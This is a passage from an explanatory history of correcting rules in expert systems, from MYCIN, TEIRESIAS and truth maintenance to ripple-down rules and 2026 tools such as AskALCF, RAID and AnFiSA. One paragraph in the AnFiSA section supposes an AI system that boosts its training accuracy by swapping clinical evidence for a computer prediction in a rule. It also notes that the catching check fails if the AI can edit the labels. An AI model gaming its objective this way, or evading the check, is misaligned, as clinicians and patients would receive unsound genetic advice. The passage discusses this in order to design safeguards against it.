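1. They checked for overlapping rules when someone entered a new one.
2. They put dependent pieces of evidence into a single rule where possible. One rule with a factor of 0.6 could cover both descriptions of the fever in the example above.
3. They arranged some rules from general to specific, so that general information gave a little support and more specific information added to it.
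4. They set the factors on dependent rules to allow for patients with complete data as well as patients with most of it missing.

They called this solution "not entirely satisfactory". An editing program can notice that two rules mention the same term, but a physician is needed to notice that two differently named findings have the same cause. Combining evidence also gives the specialist more combinations to think about, and Yu had kept his conditions apart partly to cover subtle cases he feared larger rules would miss.

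Heckerman and Horvitz preferred a different representation, the influence diagram. It is a network in which arrows run from each fact to the facts whose probability it directly affects, and each fact has a table of probabilities. Suppose Holmes remembers that it is April 1 and that he played a trick on his neighbor the year before. Adding "April Fools" to the diagram, with an arrow to "phone call", requires revising the probabilities for the phone call. The tables for burglary, earthquake and alarm stay the same.

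The change still affects more than the new entry, but the diagram shows where to look if someone has drawn the arrows correctly. It also takes more work, since the number of probabilities needed for one fact can double with each additional yes-or-no influence on it.

### Withdrawing a conclusion and whatever rests on it

Changing one rule can have side effects even when the rules involve no numbers. In ordinary deductive logic, adding premises never removes a conclusion that already follows. But much everyday reasoning is non-monotonic, meaning that new information can overturn a conclusion. For example, a doctor may reasonably assume that a blood sample is clean until the laboratory reports that skin bacteria contaminated it.

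MYCIN mostly avoided the problem by gathering evidence for and against many conclusions and choosing among them only at the end. Jon Doyle, then at MIT, found a way to withdraw only the affected conclusions instead of starting the case again, as MYCIN did when a doctor changed an answer. He described it in a 1979 article, *A Truth Maintenance System*. His program stores the reasons for each belief alongside the belief, including any assumption that something is not the case. A simplified record based on MYCIN's rules about significant organisms might look like this:

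    1. The organism came from blood.      Reason: laboratory form
    2. The sample is clean.               Reason: no report of contamination
    3. The organism is significant.       Reason: lines 1 and 2
    4. The organism needs treatment.      Reason: line 3

Suppose a report of contamination arrives. Line 2 loses its reason, so the system withdraws it, along with line 3, which depended on line 2, and line 4, which depended on line 3. Line 1 stays, because the organism still came from a blood sample. If a second, clean sample had independently shown that the organism was significant, lines 3 and 4 would stay as well. If the laboratory later discovers that it mixed up two reports, the system can restore the withdrawn lines from the reasons it kept.

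The same bookkeeping works for rules. If the record for line 3 also names the rule that connects lines 1 and 2 to it, anyone who withdraws that rule can find every conclusion in the case that relied on it. However, the system doesn't check whether a reason is good, so it would maintain conclusions based on a mistaken rule in the same way.

Doyle (1983), in *Methodological Simplicity in Expert System Construction*, proposed writing the rules themselves in this style. He had noticed that experts readily supply a rule but hesitate to attach a number to it, and that their answers vary with their mood and the day of the week. In one of his examples, a client in the 50% tax bracket who studies the market carefully should invest in high technology, with a certainty of 0.8. Doyle suspected that the missing 0.2 stood for particular exceptions the expert had not yet spelled out. He wanted rules of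 the form "A without B gives C", where B lists whatever would defeat the inference.

This also changes how people revise rules. In MYCIN, someone who found a faulty rule had to delete and replace it. In Doyle's scheme, the expert leaves the old rule in place and adds a statement of when it does not apply. The old rule works again whenever that statement is false, and the database itself contains a history of the corrections. (Pathology laboratories later used a stricter system of exceptions to limit side effects.)

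Doyle argued that writing out exceptions should take no more work in total than tuning certainty factors, because improving a numerical system eventually requires the same analysis of cases. He did not measure this. He also conceded that some probabilities come from physical measurements or long experience and may take too much work to break down into exceptions.

### Which old rule to give up

Truth maintenance works out the consequences after someone has decided what to withdraw. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson studied that decision in *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985). Alchourrón was a legal philosopher, and he and Makinson had earlier asked what happens when a legislature repeals a rule that still follows from others in the code, so that deleting the rule is not enough.

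Their account of revision concerns someone who holds a set of beliefs, together with everything that follows from them, and wants to accept a new statement p. If the old beliefs do not imply that p is false, the person simply adds it. Otherwise there are two steps:

1. Give up enough of the old beliefs that they no longer imply not-p, but lose as little as possible.
2. Add p and whatever now follows.

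The first step prevents the new statement from contradicting the old ones. The instruction to lose as little as possible rules out discarding everything and believing only p, which would be easy but useless.

To see what the theory leaves open, treat two of MYCIN's rules as if they held without exception:

A. Every organism from a normally sterile site is significant.
    B. Every significant organism needs treatment.
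    C. This organism came from a normally sterile site.

A specialist examines the patient and concludes that this organism does not need treatment. A, B and C together imply that it does, so we must give up at least one of them. Giving up any one removes the contradiction and lets us keep the other two, though giving up C means deciding that someone recorded the site incorrectly. Logic provides no reason to prefer one of these choices.

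Looking for the smallest possible change doesn't help much either. Making an exception to A for this one organism loses less than deleting the rule. But if A failed because skin bacteria often get into samples, the narrow exception leaves A wrong for the next patient. If the organism is unusual, a broad exception could withhold treatment from people who need it. A specialist has to know why the rule failed before deciding how broad the correction should be.

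Gärdenfors and Makinson later handled the choice by ranking beliefs according to how reluctant the person would be to lose them. If A ranks lowest of the three, the person gives up A. For a medical program, people who know medicine must supply the ranking. The 1985 theory also assumes that the new statement should be accepted. But the specialist who reports p may be mistaken, and the right response may be to keep the old rules.

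Data can sometimes help us choose between conflicting claims. Menzies (1999), in *Knowledge maintenance*, describes a program that compares the claims of two economists, whom he calls Dr. Thick and Dr. Thin. Dr. Thick believes that rising foreign sales increase company profits, and Dr. Thin believes that they reduce them. The program keeps both claims and sorts their consequences into separate "worlds", each free of contradiction. In Menzies's example, foreign sales rose and domestic sales fell. The world in which profits rose explains all three observed results (greater investor confidence, more wage restraint and lower inflation), while the world in which profits fell explains only two. This is a reason to favor the first world, but three observations are few, and a false claim can still fit them.

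### What a program can check

Revising one rule may require looking at many others. MYCIN's roughly 450 rules form about 100,000 pairs, and XCON, which configured computers, later grew to thousands of rules. Programs can do much of this comparison. One of the first to do so checked the rules of ONCOCIN, a system that advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, defined four kinds of problem. A few invented rules about tetracycline illustrate them:

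- Two rules conflict if they apply in the same situation but give incompatible results. One rejects tetracycline for children under 7, and another recommends it for a six-year-old.
- Two rules are redundant if they apply in the same situation and give the same result. Someone has entered the age limit twice.
- One rule subsumes another if it gives the same result under fewer conditions. A rule that rejects the drug for all children under 7 subsumes one that rejects it for children under 7 with a fever.
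- A rule is missing if a situation requires a decision and no rule supplies it. One rule covers patients under 7 and another covers those over 7, but nothing covers a child who is exactly 7.

The ONCOCIN checker grouped rules that settled the same question and made a table of every combination of their conditions. One table, for the dose of a cancer drug, had three conditions with two values each, giving eight combinations. The checker found one conflicting pair of rules, one redundant pair, and two combinations that no rule covered. It could also limit its check to the rules affected by a recent change, which made it useful for revising the system as well as building it.

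According to Suwa and colleagues, only a conflict is sure to be an error. Redundant rules may be harmless in a program that stops at the first rule that succeeds, until someone revises one copy and forgets the other. A program that uses certainty factors, however, will count the same evidence twice if it has redundant rules. A specialist might include a subsumed rule deliberately, to add a little more support in a special case. Some apparent gaps are situations that can't occur, such as a pregnant man, so an expert has to review the list.

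Later programs checked chains of rules as well as pairs. Lockheed's CHECK, described in *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness*, also reported circular rules. KB-Reducer, a checker from Bell Labs, used a method from truth maintenance to find every set of inputs that would lead to each conclusion. Preece reports in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* that KB-Reducer needed ten hours of computer time and generated 35,000 sets to check 570 rules. The number of sets could in theory triple with every additional input, though in practice rule bases stayed far below this limit.

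The checks found mistakes in systems whose developers thought they had finished testing. In *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, Preece and Shinghal ran a program called COVER on five such systems. A NASA program for diagnosing faults contained a rule that could never apply, because someone had written "off" instead of "on" in its condition. In DISPLAN, which helped Britain's health service plan patients' care, one rule concluded that a homeless patient would not be going home, while another concluded that the question of going home was irrelevant for the same patient. DISPLAN also had a redundant rule left over from an earlier revision, when someone introduced a new concept without updating all the rules it affected.

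But many of the warnings were false alarms. According to counts reproduced by Menzies, COVER reported 59 possible missing rules in DISPLAN, of which 17 were real errors, and 16 in TAPES, a program that helped 3M select products, all of which were real errors. Some false alarms came from situations in which the designers had intended the program to do nothing. Preece and Shinghal therefore describe such findings as symptoms of probable errors.

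The checkers were also least suited to the problem Heckerman and Horvitz identified. ONCOCIN treated its facts as certain, and Preece and Shinghal limited their methods to rules without numerical measures of certainty. A program can easily find two copies of a rule about fever, but it cannot tell that fever and a high white cell count partly reflect the same infection unless someone has supplied that knowledge. For the same reason, COVER may miss a gap involving two facts if no existing rule connects them.

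A rule base can pass every logical check and still be wrong. If someone mistypes the age limit for tetracycline as 70 in every rule that mentions it, the rules still agree with each other, none is redundant, and they cover patients of every age, but they deny the drug to most adults. Finding the error requires comparing the program's advice with medical knowledge or actual cases. Menzies and other researchers similarly tested published theories about how nerves and glands interact. Using the data published in support of those theories, they found errors that journal reviewers had missed.

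## Prototype programs that help experts correct rules

A specialist may see at once that an expert system's advice on a real case is wrong, but not know which of several hundred rules caused the error. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a program Davis wrote to help MYCIN's experts with this problem. It was meant to give experts much of the help they otherwise needed from a programmer, first in finding out what the system had done and then in changing its rules.

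### Asking why and how

A doctor could inspect MYCIN's reasoning by typing WHY when the program prompted for a fact, or HOW to find out where a conclusion came from.

The program answers both from a record of the rules it has used. In the chain described earlier, when MYCIN asks for the site of the sample and the doctor types WHY, the program shows RULE038, the rule about significance that uses the answer. A second WHY shows RULE090, about the need for treatment, and a third shows RULE092, about the choice of drugs.

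HOW shows which rules MYCIN used to establish a fact. A doctor who asks how MYCIN established that the organism is significant sees RULE038. If no rule supplied the fact, the answer is that someone typed it in. For facts not yet settled, HOW shows the rules the program will try.

*Major Lessons from This Work* calls this a minimal explanation system and describes its faults. The answer to WHY is a rule, so it is only as clear as the rule. Many of MYCIN's rules compress several steps of medical reasoning into one, and asking WHY repeatedly doesn't recover the missing steps. For example, the tetracycline rule doesn't mention bones and teeth. A student and a specialist get the same answer. Some rules also mix medical facts with tactics for running the consultation, which makes them hard to follow out of context.

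Questions about why MYCIN had not done something were even harder to answer. If a doctor asked why it had not considered some organism, the record didn't help, because it contained only the rules the program had tried. MYCIN had to search its rules for any that might have led to that organism and then determine why each had not applied.

*Conclusions* (1980), the last chapter of Davis's longer account of TEIRESIAS, also describes a maintenance problem. The explanation program did not read the inference engine's code, so changing how the engine worked often meant making large changes to the explanation program too.

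Most of these faults matter less to an expert looking for a mistake than to a doctor deciding whether to follow the advice. The expert already has the medical knowledge that a rule leaves out, and mainly needs to know which rules the program used.

### From a wrong organism to a new rule

In Davis's example, patient 281 had a bacterial infection of the blood. MYCIN listed E. coli and Pseudomonas as the likely organisms. The expert replied that the list should leave out Pseudomonas and include Klebsiella and a type of Proteus.

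TEIRESIAS then offered three choices. The expert could track down the problem himself, let the program guide him, or leave it for another day. According to *Knowledge Acquisition I* (1980), another chapter of the longer account, he had taken the first route in an earlier telling of the same example, using the explanation commands. This time he let the program guide him:

1. TEIRESIAS displayed RULE184, the rule that had pointed to Pseudomonas. The rule gives weak support (0.3) to Pseudomonas if the organism is gram-negative, is rod-shaped, can grow with or without oxygen, and belongs to no known category.
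2. The expert thought the rule was correct but that its last condition should have failed. MYCIN should have worked out that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family that includes E. coli.
3. TEIRESIAS displayed the two rules that might have established this and marked the condition on which each had failed. One dealt with meningitis in babies up to about two months old, the other with infections caught in the hospital. The expert accepted both rules and agreed that neither should have applied to this patient.
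4. That left only a missing rule, so the program asked for one that would place the organism among the Enterobacteriaceae.

By now the question was much narrower than "what do you know about blood infections?" Davis considered this the great advantage of working from a mistake, because the expert may never have put the necessary rule into words.

The expert typed two conditions in English. The infection had to be a primary bacteremia (the patient's diagnosis), and the sample had to come from a normally sterile site. TEIRESIAS interpreted the text roughly word by word and turned the two conditions into four, one of which was that the patient had caught the infection in the hospital. It then translated its stored version of the rule back into English. The expert saw the mistakes, reworded two conditions and deleted the other two.

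Next, TEIRESIAS compared the rule with others on the same subject, using a statistical summary it compiled from the existing rules, called a rule model. A topic counted as typical if at least 30% of the rules in a group mentioned it. Two topics counted as going together if the second appeared in at least 80% of the rules that mentioned the first. Davis had some reason to expect such patterns, because three of the project's clinicians had separately sorted 300 rules into groups of similar ones and disagreed substantially about only six.

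The model for this subject summarized six rules. According to the model, rules that mention the site and the infection usually also mention the portal of entry, the route by which the organism got into the body. The new rule did not, so TEIRESIAS offered to add a condition about it. For the value it took this patient's portal of entry, the gastrointestinal tract. The expert accepted. He turned down a second suggestion, that the rule should also draw a conclusion about the organism's exact identity. The finished rule, RULE383, amounts to this:

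    IF    the infection is primary bacteremia
    AND   the sample came from a normally sterile site
    AND   the organism entered through the gastrointestinal tract
    THEN  there is strong evidence (0.8) that it is one of the Enterobacteriaceae

TEIRESIAS prompted the expert for his reason for adding the rule, stored it and reran the case with the saved answers. The rerun corrected all three errors. Because the category was now known, RULE184 no longer applied and Pseudomonas dropped off the list. Another rule, which had failed earlier because it needed the category, now added Klebsiella and Proteus.

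The demonstration is neat partly because Davis arranged it. He created the fault by deleting a rule and every reference to it, so he knew in advance that one new rule could repair the fault. The stored record credits RULE383 to "Dr. Davis", which suggests that he also acted as the expert.

The condition about the portal of entry is somewhat doubtful. TEIRESIAS measures the strength of a pattern by adding the certainty factors of the rules that show it, and for this pattern the sum was 1.23. The six rules had factors of 0.33, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1 and 1, so at most two of them can have shown the pattern. The value "gastrointestinal tract" came from a single patient. If bacteria of the same family entered the next patient's blood through the urinary tract, RULE383 would not apply. Davis acknowledged that the right condition might be more general. Rerunning the case could not settle this, because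 the rule was sure to fit that patient.

Davis acknowledged the risks of a program that relies on what earlier rules look like. When TEIRESIAS interpreted an expert's English, it gave more weight to the rule model than to the words, so it tended to "hear what it expects to hear." If the existing rules were wrong, or a poor guide to the next one, it could keep pushing the expert in the wrong direction. *Conclusions* compares the program to an overly eager student and says it would be useful to have a way to tell it to keep quiet and listen. The chapter also says that no users had yet tested TEIRESIAS rigorously.

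### What the MYCIN team learned about experts

The team's main lesson, which agrees with Davis's approach, was that experts found it easier to criticize rules and suggest changes when they had a particular case in front of them than in the abstract. First versions of rules were often too general, and the best way to find the exceptions was to run cases and look at the results. The team based this on experience and did not count how many mistakes each method caught. Davis limited the claim to the later stages of building a system, when one or a few rules are missing. Early on, when whole areas of a subject are missing, it makes more sense to work on groups of rules.

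TEIRESIAS also recorded who wrote each new rule, when they wrote it, which patient prompted it and why they added it. The team had learned to keep these records because MYCIN's experts were occasionally astonished by an old rule that seemed to make very little sense, and wondered why anyone had added it. MYCIN could print these details but made no other use of them.

Such a record may contain little. The entry for RULE383 gives as its reason that the system had failed to work out the organism's category, which let RULE184 reach the wrong conclusion. That explains why a new rule was needed, but not why this one is medically correct. A later reviewer would have to ask Davis, who might be unreachable or might have forgotten.

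Other things people needed to know before changing the system were not recorded anywhere. *Conclusions* gives the example of two lists in MYCIN. One contained parts of the body in alphabetical order, which had no significance. The other contained rule numbers in an order that looked arbitrary but was crucial to how the system performed. Until shortly before Davis wrote, neither fact appeared in the program or its documentation.

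Some rules strengthen a conclusion only when there is already some evidence for it, so they have to run after the rules that supply the evidence. This related restriction was at first in an obscure part of the inference engine's code. Davis eventually expressed it as a meta-rule, a rule about the use of other rules, which people could read and edit like any other.

When several experts contributed, they sometimes used different concepts, not just different words for the same concept, and the team had no tool for reaching agreement. *Major Lessons from This Work* reports that the best solution the team found was to put one person, a knowledge base "czar", in charge of keeping the rules coherent. The quality of the rules therefore depended heavily on one person, even though many people could edit them.

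The team had hoped to reduce the need for knowledge engineers, but mostly failed. Tools like TEIRESIAS would probably be enough for very simple subjects, but experts seemed to have less time to spend on the program as subjects became more complex. The team also considered having a program read simplified versions of journal articles, but concluded that preparing the articles would take as much thought as writing the rules.

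*Conclusions* suggests why knowledge engineers are hard to replace. While a new expert gets used to the way the program divides up the subject, the engineer has to reinterpret what the expert says as well as translate it. Experts also tend to think of a series of decisions as a flowchart. Turning a flowchart into separate rules is always possible but sometimes means rethinking the knowledge itself. TEIRESIAS could record what an expert told it, with some corrections, but it could not tell him that his way of looking at the subject was the problem.

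### Deciding which rule was at fault

A program can also correct the rules itself, using cases that specialists have already solved. SEEK2, developed at Rutgers University in the 1980s, ran a set of rules on a library of cases with known diagnoses, tried making individual rules easier or harder to satisfy, and looked for changes that increased the number of correct answers. It tested each proposed change on the whole library, whereas TEIRESIAS tried a new rule on a single patient.

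Programs that learn rules from cases need a library of them, and Davis pointed out that in many subjects nobody had collected one. Where a library does exist, such a program may find a rule that no expert has thought of, whereas TEIRESIAS depends on an expert who already knows what the rule should be.

The harder problem is finding the rule that caused the error, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. When a program chains several rules together, a wrong final answer does not show which rule was wrong. Patient 281 illustrates this if we imagine a refinement program given only the list of organisms and the correct answer.

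The expert considered RULE184 correct, although it is the obvious rule to change because it put Pseudomonas on the list. Cutting its certainty factor from 0.3 to 0.1 would put Pseudomonas below MYCIN's threshold of 0.2, which would remove it from the list and improve the score for this patient. But Klebsiella and Proteus would still be missing, and MYCIN might then fail to list Pseudomonas for patients who had it.

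A cleverer repair would be to remove the hospital condition from RULE050, the rule for infections caught in the hospital. The rule would then place any gram-negative, rod-shaped organism that can grow with or without oxygen among the Enterobacteriaceae. This would probably correct all three errors for patient 281. But RULE184 requires the same three features and an unknown category. The category of such organisms would now always be known, so RULE184 could never apply again. A library with many real Pseudomonas infections would reveal this problem, but a small library might not contain any.

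The MYCIN team decided that working out which rules were at fault took considerable expertise, so they left most of it to the expert. They did count how often each rule applied across a set of test cases, which helped them find rules to check. A person still had to decide whether a rule that never applied had a mistake in its conditions or was sound but covered a rare situation.

### A help desk that diagnoses its own failures

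Systems built on language models have a similar problem. AskALCF answers questions from people who use the supercomputers at the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility in Illinois. It searches a collection of documents and passes what it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026) point out in *AskALCF* that a bad answer may result from a missing document, a failed search, poor instructions, a mistake by the model or a broken tool. Each cause needs a different repair, usually by a different team.

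AskALCF determines the cause of a failure by trying 28 rules in order until one applies. Much of the decision depends on whether the passages that the search returned contained enough to answer the user and, if not, whether the information was anywhere in the collection. If the information was missing, someone has to write a new page. Otherwise, the search is at fault and a new page would not help. A second program, based on a language model, then looks for further evidence and can change the conclusion, but only for seven kinds of rule whose evidence it can check for itself.

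People improve these rules and instructions through small, separate changes. Before trying a change, a reviewer names the cases it should fix and the cases it should leave alone. The team accepts the change only if results improve on the cases it was meant to fix and stay stable on the others. Staff must also approve any change to the documents themselves.

To measure progress, three scientists labeled a sample of answers with the correct diagnosis, and a fourth settled disagreements. The team tried twelve changes and accepted three, which together raised agreement with the experts from 108 to 123 out of 150. On the 52 answers that the team had kept out of the design work, agreement rose from 35 to 40.

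The gains are modest, and the team checked how much of a gain like this could be due to chance. Editing an instruction without changing its meaning still altered 9 of 171 diagnoses in one run and 11 in another. The first accepted change is probably not due to chance, because it used stored verdicts and corrected nine cases without making any others wrong. The other two gained only three cases each, so chance is harder to rule out.

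The share of the 2,174 answers that the program could not diagnose also fell, from 41.4% to 14.2%. But only 150 of the answers have expert labels, so nobody knows how many of the other diagnoses are right.

Jiang and colleagues also tested two repairs, one of which was a new page about AI coding tools. On the four questions it was written for, the share of relevant facts that the answers used rose from 7% to 20%, compared with 6% for an unrelated page of the same size. They gave the page directly to the model, so this did not test whether the search would have found it. In a larger set of questions, 76% of the facts missing from the search results were already in the collection, so a help desk that responded to every bad answer by writing more documentation would usually have been adding to the collection when the 
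search needed fixing.

When the paper appeared, no expert-approved change to the documents had yet reached the live system.

### One correction that suggests others

A mistake in one entry of a knowledge base often recurs in many others. *Scaling Expert Feedback with Reflective Edit Propagation in Compositional Knowledge Bases* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes RAID, a program built at the engineering company Bosch that tries to correct every instance of a mistake after an expert has corrected one.

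The example is a dictionary of tests for computer chips. Each test's name is a string of symbols, and a language model drafted the descriptions. Suppose the model described GLS1 as "glass layer 1" when engineers use it for a high-precision glass layer. The description of every test with GLS1 in its name will then be wrong. When an expert corrects one of them, RAID identifies the symbol involved, finds the other tests that use it and drafts new descriptions. The expert must approve each step before the next begins.

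The design grew out of a formative study with six semiconductor experts, done before building to find out what users need. The experts preferred to correct the full description of a test, even though the mistake was often in the meaning of one symbol. They welcomed the idea of spreading a correction, but worried that the program might misinterpret one edit and spread the error across a large dictionary.

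Guo and colleagues tested RAID with 240 simulated corrections to a public list of drug names, which are also built from reusable parts. It correctly detected whether the meaning had changed in 239 of them. It then spread 159 corrections to other entries and found every entry that needed one. For 153 of these corrections, it found no unrelated entries. The other six brought in 139 unrelated entries because one drug's name appeared inside another's. For example, a correction to tretinoin also retrieved isotretinoin, and a correction to rutin retrieved the cancer drug ibrutinib. RAID then rewrote 115 descriptions that had been correct.

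On average, about 99% of the program's matches were correct. But when a program spreads a correction wrongly, it usually makes more than one error. The tretinoin edit alone led to 42 wrong rewrites.

In normal use these would be proposals that an expert could reject. In a separate study, four experts tried RAID with the company's own data and rated how well it captured their intentions at 4 out of 5. But they wanted a clearer idea of how far a change would spread before approving it, and they found reviewing proposals one at a time slow, even when all of them were correct. The corrections that spread furthest therefore take longest to check, and mistakes in them do the most damage. The study did not measure how many wrong proposals the experts would catch.

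### Checking the evidence behind a changed rule

*Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues, 2026) describes AnFiSA, a program whose rules look much more like MYCIN's. AnFiSA helps geneticists search a patient's DNA for variants that might cause disease. It checks its rules in order and keeps or discards each variant according to the first rule that fits, so anyone can trace a decision to one rule. In a demonstration with 5.6 million variants from a public dataset, the program kept 55 and could list every test a given variant had gone through.

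The new idea is to label each rule with the kind of evidence it should use. Bouzinier and colleagues call these labels meta-predicates. For example, one rule discards any variant with a frequency above 1% in a large population database, because a variant that common is unlikely to cause a rare disease. The rule is labeled as using evidence from population genetics that concerns the variant itself. A separate dictionary classifies more than 100 kinds of data in the same terms. When someone changes the rule, the program checks its labels against the data it now uses.

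Suppose an AI system improves its accuracy on its training data by changing a rule to accept a computer's prediction that a variant is harmful in place of a record of disease in patients. The rule's labels still require clinical evidence, so the changed rule fails the check, and people can investigate before the rule affects anyone. This assumes that the AI system cannot also edit the labels.

The check requires only that at least one item of data in the rule match each label. If someone added a condition about the whole gene to the frequency rule, the rule would still pass, because the frequency matches the label about the variant. Bouzinier and colleagues chose this version because some legitimate rules mix several kinds of evidence and a stricter check would raise too many false alarms. The check also does not test whether a rule is medically right. If someone mistyped 1% as 10%, the rule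 would still use the same data and pass.

People also have to classify the data correctly. The scheme allows only one answer for how a piece of data was obtained, but the paper classifies population frequencies as "Statistical Genetics Evidence" in one place and "Experimental, Other" in another.

TEIRESIAS compared a new rule with patterns in earlier rules, whether those patterns were good or bad. AnFiSA instead uses an openly stated standard that other people can dispute, but experts have to write all the labels. Bouzinier and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept and call for trials that compare error rates with and without the check, but nobody has run one yet.

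### Editing a rule and editing a trained model

MYCIN runs the same rules that experts correct, so a correction such as a new age limit applies from the next consultation.

A trained language model has no such rule to edit. Its behavior comes from billions of numbers that developers set through training. Developers may also write a document describing how the model should behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, but editing the document doesn't change the numbers without further training.

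Further training adjusts many of the model's numbers at once, and developers cannot read those numbers the way an expert reads a rule. A developer who revises the guidance and retrains the model must still test whether the model's behavior changed as intended, and in which situations.

Instructions that a model receives with each question fall between the two. They take effect at once but change the model's behavior only partly. As their second repair, Jiang and colleagues changed AskALCF's instructions to stop it from asking users for clarification when it already had enough information. Over 288 questions, one language model's requests for clarification fell from 128 to 101, and another's fell from 68 to 37. But both models also failed more often to ask when they should have. These failures rose from 4 to 9 for the first model and from 17 to 24 for the second. The team could not tell how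 much of the effect came from what the new instruction said and how much from changing the text at all.

Changing a rule can also have side effects, as loosening RULE050 would, but a person can find that one by reading two rules side by side. To find the side effects of changing a model's instructions, a person has to run the questions again, preferably more than once.

### What a prototype leaves untested

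*Conclusions* describes building a large knowledge base as a long-term job that is never really finished. The published TEIRESIAS session covers one rule, added on December 18, 1975. By the time Davis wrote that chapter, TEIRESIAS and MYCIN together had outgrown the available computers and were already too slow under a normal load.

A prototype's inventors are also available to help. They remember which list has to stay in order, and they can explain a reason that someone wrote down too briefly. After ten years, the people correcting the rules may never have met them. An expert who checks a dozen proposed changes carefully during a study may approve the thousandth without reading it. The test cases also go out of date, because Argonne keeps changing its machines and software. An answer that scientists labeled correct in 2026 may be wrong a few years later, and someone will have to relabel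 it.

Most importantly, researchers recruit experts for a study and set aside time for them to make corrections. In a working hospital or laboratory, an expert who notices a mistake has other work to do and may find it quicker to ignore the program's advice than to correct the rule. Only the records of a system in daily use can show whether people keep making corrections under those conditions.

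## Rules corrected case by case in pathology laboratories

GARVAN-ES1 was one of the first medical expert systems in daily use. At the Garvan Institute of Medical Research in Sydney, it added comments to thyroid test results to help doctors interpret them. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) reports that staff maintained the system continuously from 1984 until at least 1989, so they kept correcting its rules after it went into service.

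By the early 1990s GARVAN-ES1 had about 650 rules covering 60 diagnoses, and a small change to one rule could have large effects elsewhere. *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*, by Gaines and Compton, reports that the system's maintainers managed to add only about two rules a day.

Paul Compton, who had helped build the system, looked for the cause in how experts respond when asked for a rule. In *Diabetes expert systems*, Compton and Jansen (1990) concluded that experts justify their decisions but never report how they reached them, and that the justification depends on the context in which someone asks for it.

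Suppose a zoologist identifies an animal as a toad. If a colleague asks why it isn't a frog, she points to its short back legs. If the colleague asks why it isn't a leopard, since it has black spots, she says that it croaks. Both are good answers, but "if it croaks, conclude that it is a toad" is a bad rule, because frogs croak too. In Compton and Jansen's view, GARVAN-ES1 was hard to maintain because its builders had turned many such answers into rules without the context that made them accurate.

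"Never" is a strong word for a conclusion drawn from maintaining one system. The eye-movement studies of radiologists that Boden cited offer some support, but they show only that experts' accounts of their own thinking can be wrong. The method Compton and Jansen proposed works as long as experts are good at saying what distinguishes one case from another, regardless of how well they understand their own thinking.

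### A tree of exceptions

The method is called ripple-down rules. In its strict form, an expert who disagrees with the program about a case adds a new rule that applies only where the old one was wrong, and nobody edits or deletes existing rules.

Each rule can have two branches. The exception branch leads to a rule that the program tries if the first rule's conditions hold. The "if not" branch leads to a rule that it tries if they fail. The program handles a case as follows:

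1. It starts with a default rule, which is always true and usually gives the most common conclusion.
2. When a rule's conditions hold, the program notes that rule's conclusion in place of the previous one and follows the exception branch.
3. When the conditions fail, it keeps the previous conclusion and follows the "if not" branch.
4. When there is no rule on the branch, it stops and reports the last conclusion it noted.

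If the conclusion is wrong, the new rule goes on the empty branch where the program stopped. The program keeps each rule with the case that prompted it, called the cornerstone case. It shows the expert the new case beside the cornerstone case of the rule that gave the wrong conclusion. For the new rule's condition, the expert picks something that is true of the new case and false of the cornerstone case.

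Gaines and Compton print part of a tree that Compton made when he rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 in this way. Without the irrelevant branches, it has three rules. T3 is a thyroid hormone, FTI is an estimate of how much of another thyroid hormone is free in the blood, and TSH is the pituitary hormone that stimulates the thyroid. The diagnoses are code numbers, and each rule after the default includes the number of its cornerstone case.

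    Rule 0   always                        no thyroid disorder
      EXCEPT
      Rule 2   T3 low and FTI low          diagnosis 32
        EXCEPT
        Rule 25   TSH high                 diagnosis 11

Patient 41 has low T3, low FTI and high TSH. All three rules hold, so the program reports diagnosis 11, but the expert wants diagnosis 15. Rule 25 gave the wrong answer, so the program shows patient 41 beside patient 25. The two records differ in only a few entries, including whether the patient was sick. The expert picks that entry as the condition for a new rule, which goes on the exception branch of Rule 25.

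Patient 79 also has low T3 and low FTI, but the record has no TSH result. Rule 25 therefore fails, and the program falls back on diagnosis 32 from Rule 2. The right diagnosis is 14. (The paper's text says 01 at this point, but its table of cases and its finished tree both have 14.) This time the comparison is with patient 2, whose TSH was normal and whose record did not have the entry "hypothyroid". The expert uses both differences and adds "sick", which is true of both patients and so only makes the rule narrower. The new rule goes on the "if not" branch of Rule 25:

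    Rule 0   always                        no thyroid disorder
      EXCEPT
      Rule 2   T3 low and FTI low          diagnosis 32
        EXCEPT
        Rule 25   TSH high                 diagnosis 11
          EXCEPT
          Rule 41   sick                   diagnosis 15
        IF NOT RULE 25
        Rule 79   TSH missing, hypothyroid
                  and sick                 diagnosis 14

Patient 25 still gets diagnosis 11, because that patient was not sick, and patient 2 still gets diagnosis 32.

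### How far a correction can spread

Rule 41 can only change the diagnosis of patients who would otherwise have received diagnosis 11 from Rule 25, so the expert doesn't have to look at the hundreds of other rules. A specialist who added a third weak rule about Streptococcus to MYCIN couldn't be sure that its effects would be limited in this way.

A ripple-down tree has no certainty factors, and in the basic method the conclusion of one rule never becomes a condition of another, so the program can't build chains of reasoning as MYCIN did. Compton, Preston and colleagues say in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* that doing without such chains keeps a case on the same path through the tree as the number of rules grows. The method therefore suits tasks like commenting on test results better than tasks in which one part of the answer depends on another.

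The protection is also incomplete. Suppose thirty earlier patients had correctly received diagnosis 11 from Rule 25, and five of them were sick. Rule 41 would now give those five patients diagnosis 15, and nothing would alert the expert, because the program stored only patient 25. Compton and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Brian Gaines had suggested from early on that the program should store every case it processed and check new rules against all of them.

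Correcting one case at a time also produces more rules than necessary. An exception applies only beneath the rule it corrects, so an expert may have to enter the same medical knowledge again elsewhere in the tree. Compton's hand-built tree for 9,514 thyroid cases had 550 rules containing 731 conditions. Induct, a program by Gaines that derives ripple-down rules from a whole set of cases at once, needed 174 rules and 478 conditions. The extra rules did little harm to accuracy. When both sets of rules were built from the first 8,000 cases, the hand-built rules were wrong on 2.8% of the remaining cases and Induct's on 2.3%.

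The rate of rule writing rose from two a day to about ten an hour. Some of the gain may have come from writing rules for subject matter that the old system had already covered.

### Ten years of thyroid tests

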